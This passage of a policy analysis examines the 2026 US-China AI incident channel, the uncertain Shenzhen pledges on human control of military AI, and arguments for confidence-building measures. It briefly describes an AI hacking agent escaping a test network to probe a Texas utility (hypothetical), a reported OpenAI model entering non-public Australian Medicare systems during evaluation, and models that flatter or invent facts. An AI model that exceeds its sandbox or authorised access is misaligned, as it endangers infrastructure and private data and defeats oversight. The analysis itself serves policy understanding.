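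China accepted the channel six days after the New York meeting, whereas the 2024 sentence on nuclear decisions took more than a year to negotiate. The quick acceptance is good evidence that Beijing does not object to incident notification in principle. But there was very little to negotiate, since neither text names an office, sets a deadline or defines an incident. A week after both governments had announced the channel, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described an emergency system as a future U.S. proposal.

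### How an incident channel would work

Bessent wants each government to be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills on a copy of an electricity network. Because of a configuration error, the agent reaches the internet and starts probing a real power company in Texas. Half an hour later, the Americans detect an intrusion from China that looks to them like preparation for an attack. Meanwhile, the Chinese engineers discover the mistake and stop the agent. They tell their regulator, who tells the office that runs the channel. That office sends the Americans a message saying when the agent escaped, which network addresses it used and when the engineers shut it down. American investigators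 can check these details against their own logs before anyone in Washington proposes to retaliate.

A similar accident affected a third country, Australia, in June 2026. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the Australian government did not hear about the incident until September. The speed of a channel between governments depends on how quickly companies report incidents to them, and neither published text specifies when a company must do so.

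EconoTimes reported that, as of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents the governments would report, or what either should do after an alert. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article described by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that one country could still mistake a technical event for an attack unless the two share criteria for giving notice and an understanding of how to respond.

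The two governments may find it hard to agree on a threshold for reporting incidents because they fear different things. Lonergan points out that China sees AI as a risk to Communist Party rule as well as to international security. Beijing might therefore want to report, or complain about, an American chatbot that spreads forbidden political material in China, though Washington would hardly consider that an incident.

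Bessent's description also leaves open whether a government can use the channel to ask a question. In the Texas example, the Americans noticed the intrusion while the Chinese were still working out what had happened, so the Americans would have gained most from asking, "Is this yours?" It is also unclear what counts as a country's own model. Many Chinese companies let anyone download their models, so a criminal in a third country could use one to attack an American hospital. Beijing might not know about such an attack, and it isn't clear whether it would have to report one.

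For an accident with a weapon, the most important question is whether the PLA is connected to the channel, and neither published text says that it is. If a Chinese military drone turned towards an American ship and the only AI channel ran between the two economic teams, a warning would have to pass from the drone's unit to its headquarters, then to the Central Military Commission, the vice premier's office, the US Treasury, the Pentagon and finally the ship. Even if each of these six handovers took only 15 minutes, the warning would take an hour and a half to arrive. That might be fast enough for a network intrusion, where governments usually need time to find out who is responsible, but it would be too slow to help the ship's captain.

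### What follows from economic leadership

Scott Bessent and He Lifeng also lead the trade negotiations between the two countries, and neither commands any forces. He Lifeng can bring in China's civilian ministries and the regulators of AI companies, but he can't order the PLA to explain how it tests a drone. The talks are therefore much better suited to discussing commercial models than weapons.

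That may still help with military AI, because armed forces increasingly use the same kinds of models. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the governments also plan to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models. No earlier official arrangement between the two countries came so close to an exchange on testing. If engineers agreed on a way to detect models that flatter their users or invent facts, PLA testers could apply it to a command tool without meeting their American counterparts. However, China's public summary does not list this work or two other subjects that Bessent expected to discuss: checks on models before release and human authority over consequential decisions. So far, these items appear mainly in American accounts of the agenda.

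Having economic officials lead the talks also ties them to trade. In Geneva in 2024, China used the AI meeting to ask for relief from American technology controls. In 2026 the two sides seem to have kept the subjects further apart. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Xi still met Trump three days later and discussed AI with him. That is a good sign for the dialogue, but Xi had many other reasons to hold the meeting, so it is weak evidence of how much Beijing values the AI talks themselves.

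A collapse of the tariff truce would be a harder test, because the same officials would be fighting a trade war while they were supposed to be answering each other's alerts. But unlike most American and Chinese military officers, these trade negotiators meet often and know each other well, so they already have the "habit of talking" that Kelly and colleagues' title calls for before the first AI crisis.

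The two governments had promised another exchange on AI in November but had not announced a date by the 17th. It is unclear whether officials have since met separately or treated the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange.

### Dong Jun's speech and the military memorandum

On 16 September, four days before the New York meeting, Chinese defence minister Dong Jun opened the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing. He urged countries to "prepare before it rains" for the risks of AI, space and other new domains, according to Executive Digest's *Ministro da Defesa chinês pede prevenção face a riscos da IA* (2026). CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026) reported that delegates from nearly 100 countries and regions attended, and that Dong also wanted major powers to play a bigger part in security.

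Foreign reports put AI in their headlines, but Xinhua's short English report, *China's defense minister urges vigilance against hegemonism, militarism* (2026), doesn't mention it. The report covers the dangers named in its title and adds only that preventing crises before they erupt is the more crucial approach. AI was probably not the main message Beijing wanted foreigners to take from the speech. Dong's call for preparation and dialogue is friendlier than saying nothing, but he addressed it to countries in general, and he doesn't command the units that would have to prepare.

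The clearest military result of Xi's visit had no stated connection with AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which the PLA's English-language website republished, lists the AI dialogue and channel as the seventh item. A separate paragraph after the list says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Whoever drafted the list evidently regarded the AI channel and the military memorandum as separate work.

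The memorandum is still the most likely way to involve the PLA. The two militaries could use it to agree that their existing crisis contacts also cover malfunctioning uncrewed craft, without having to mention "super intelligence." ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on military dialogue and working-level contact as an effort to make stability last. The same report described the Chinese statement as light on details. Neither government has said in its published account that the memorandum will cover AI.

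The defence ministry's known remarks since then are about military contacts in general, such as its spokesman's 13 November comment about dialogues at different levels. It is unclear whether the ministry or the PLA has commented on the AI channel.

### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests that they remained far apart on international rules.

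The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. He called the agreement very important and one of the trip's main achievements. No written statement from either government contains the agreement, and AsiaOne quotes Bessent describing it in three different ways.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contains the closest statement in the Chinese account. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He did not mention the military.

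To see how much the versions differ, suppose a Chinese general orders a blockade and sends out a hundred drones that choose which ships to attack.

| Version | What it would commit China to | The drones in the blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent: humans "always be involved in any military decisions" that SI makes | A person takes some part in every military decision made by AI, however small. | A person must be involved in each choice of target. |
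| Bessent: SI not "autonomous for major military actions" | AI does not act alone in major actions. Minor ones are free. | It depends on whether sinking one ship is a major action. |
| Bessent: no "major military operation" launched without a human | A person is involved when a major operation begins. | Allowed, because the general ordered the blockade. |
| Xi: the two countries should ensure that AI stays under human control | A general aim for all AI, civilian as well as military, with no specified decision. | Under China's 2022 paper, probably acceptable if people control the drones and can suspend them at any time. |

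The first version would be the strictest limit on military AI that either country has accepted, which makes it hard to believe. Many warships can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor would be too slow, and a rule covering every military decision would seem to forbid this if AI controlled the guns. A year earlier at the UN, the Trump administration had also dismissed "meaningful human control" as a political slogan. It is unlikely to have accepted something so broad in conversation without putting it in writing. The third version would change almost nothing, since no government is known to want AI to start a major operation by itself.

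The first and third versions also use the weak verb "involved", which covers even an officer who watches a screen while software picks the targets. Xi's word, "control", is stricter, but he did not specify in that sentence which decisions people must control.

There is some reason to believe Bessent. He leads the American side of the AI talks, and Xi had no obvious reason to object, since Chinese diplomats have insisted for years that relevant weapons stay under human control. But the Chinese readout records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship, while it presents the sentence on AI as Xi's own view of what the countries should do. He had expressed nearly the same view in September, when, according to the Chinese readout, he said AI should be "kept under human control".

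Bessent had also said before the summit that he wanted to discuss human authority over consequential decisions, and he may have taken Xi's general remark as agreement on that point. Most likely, the presidents agreed in broad terms that people should stay in charge but did not settle any wording. They could have reached a more precise understanding in private, but officials who can't quote it would have little use for it.

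The Shenzhen understanding has no agreed text, unlike the wording on nuclear decisions agreed in Lima. A Chinese diplomat asked about it could repeat Xi's sentence, which adds nothing to China's earlier official papers.

### The case for confidence-building

Lonergan argued in early November that it is more useful to treat the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, and that it would be a mistake to judge them as arms control. They would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance of power between the two, and nobody could verify or enforce them.

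Lonergan argues that both countries want to win but also fear how AI might affect decisions about nuclear weapons. Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins", and China's current five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. Measures of this kind suit such rivals because neither has to stop competing first. Lonergan draws on the experience of the United States and the Soviet Union, though she expects today's rivalry and the nature of AI to create new difficulties.

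Bessent defends the talks similarly. In a speech on 10 November, he presented the dialogue as protection against shared dangers but warned that the two powers should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS*. After Shenzhen, he said the understanding on military AI would not affect the competition. He also called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks.

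The most serious objection to this case is that Beijing has left military hotlines unanswered when it was angry with Washington. An AI incident channel would have little value if China stopped using it in a crisis. An economic channel might work better, since leaders and their advisers stayed in touch when China suspended military and arms control talks over Taiwan, but nobody has tested it.

American and Soviet leaders used their hotline as commanders of their own forces, but the AI channel so far has no comparable link to anyone who operates weapons. Lonergan's case is therefore stronger for accidents with commercial models than for the military dangers that most concern her.

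A government could also abuse the channel by reporting a deliberate cyberattack as an escaped test, so the other side would need enough technical detail to check the claim. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even those. The two governments could sensibly start by agreeing on what each alert must contain, which would make false reports harder without requiring either country to give the other access to its systems.

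These objections do not show that Lonergan chose the wrong standard. She judges the channel by whether the governments settle who answers, what they report and whether the military is included. Critics who complain that it has no inspectors want a different kind of arrangement. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but they may also have to decide the future of the tariff truce there, which could leave little time for AI.
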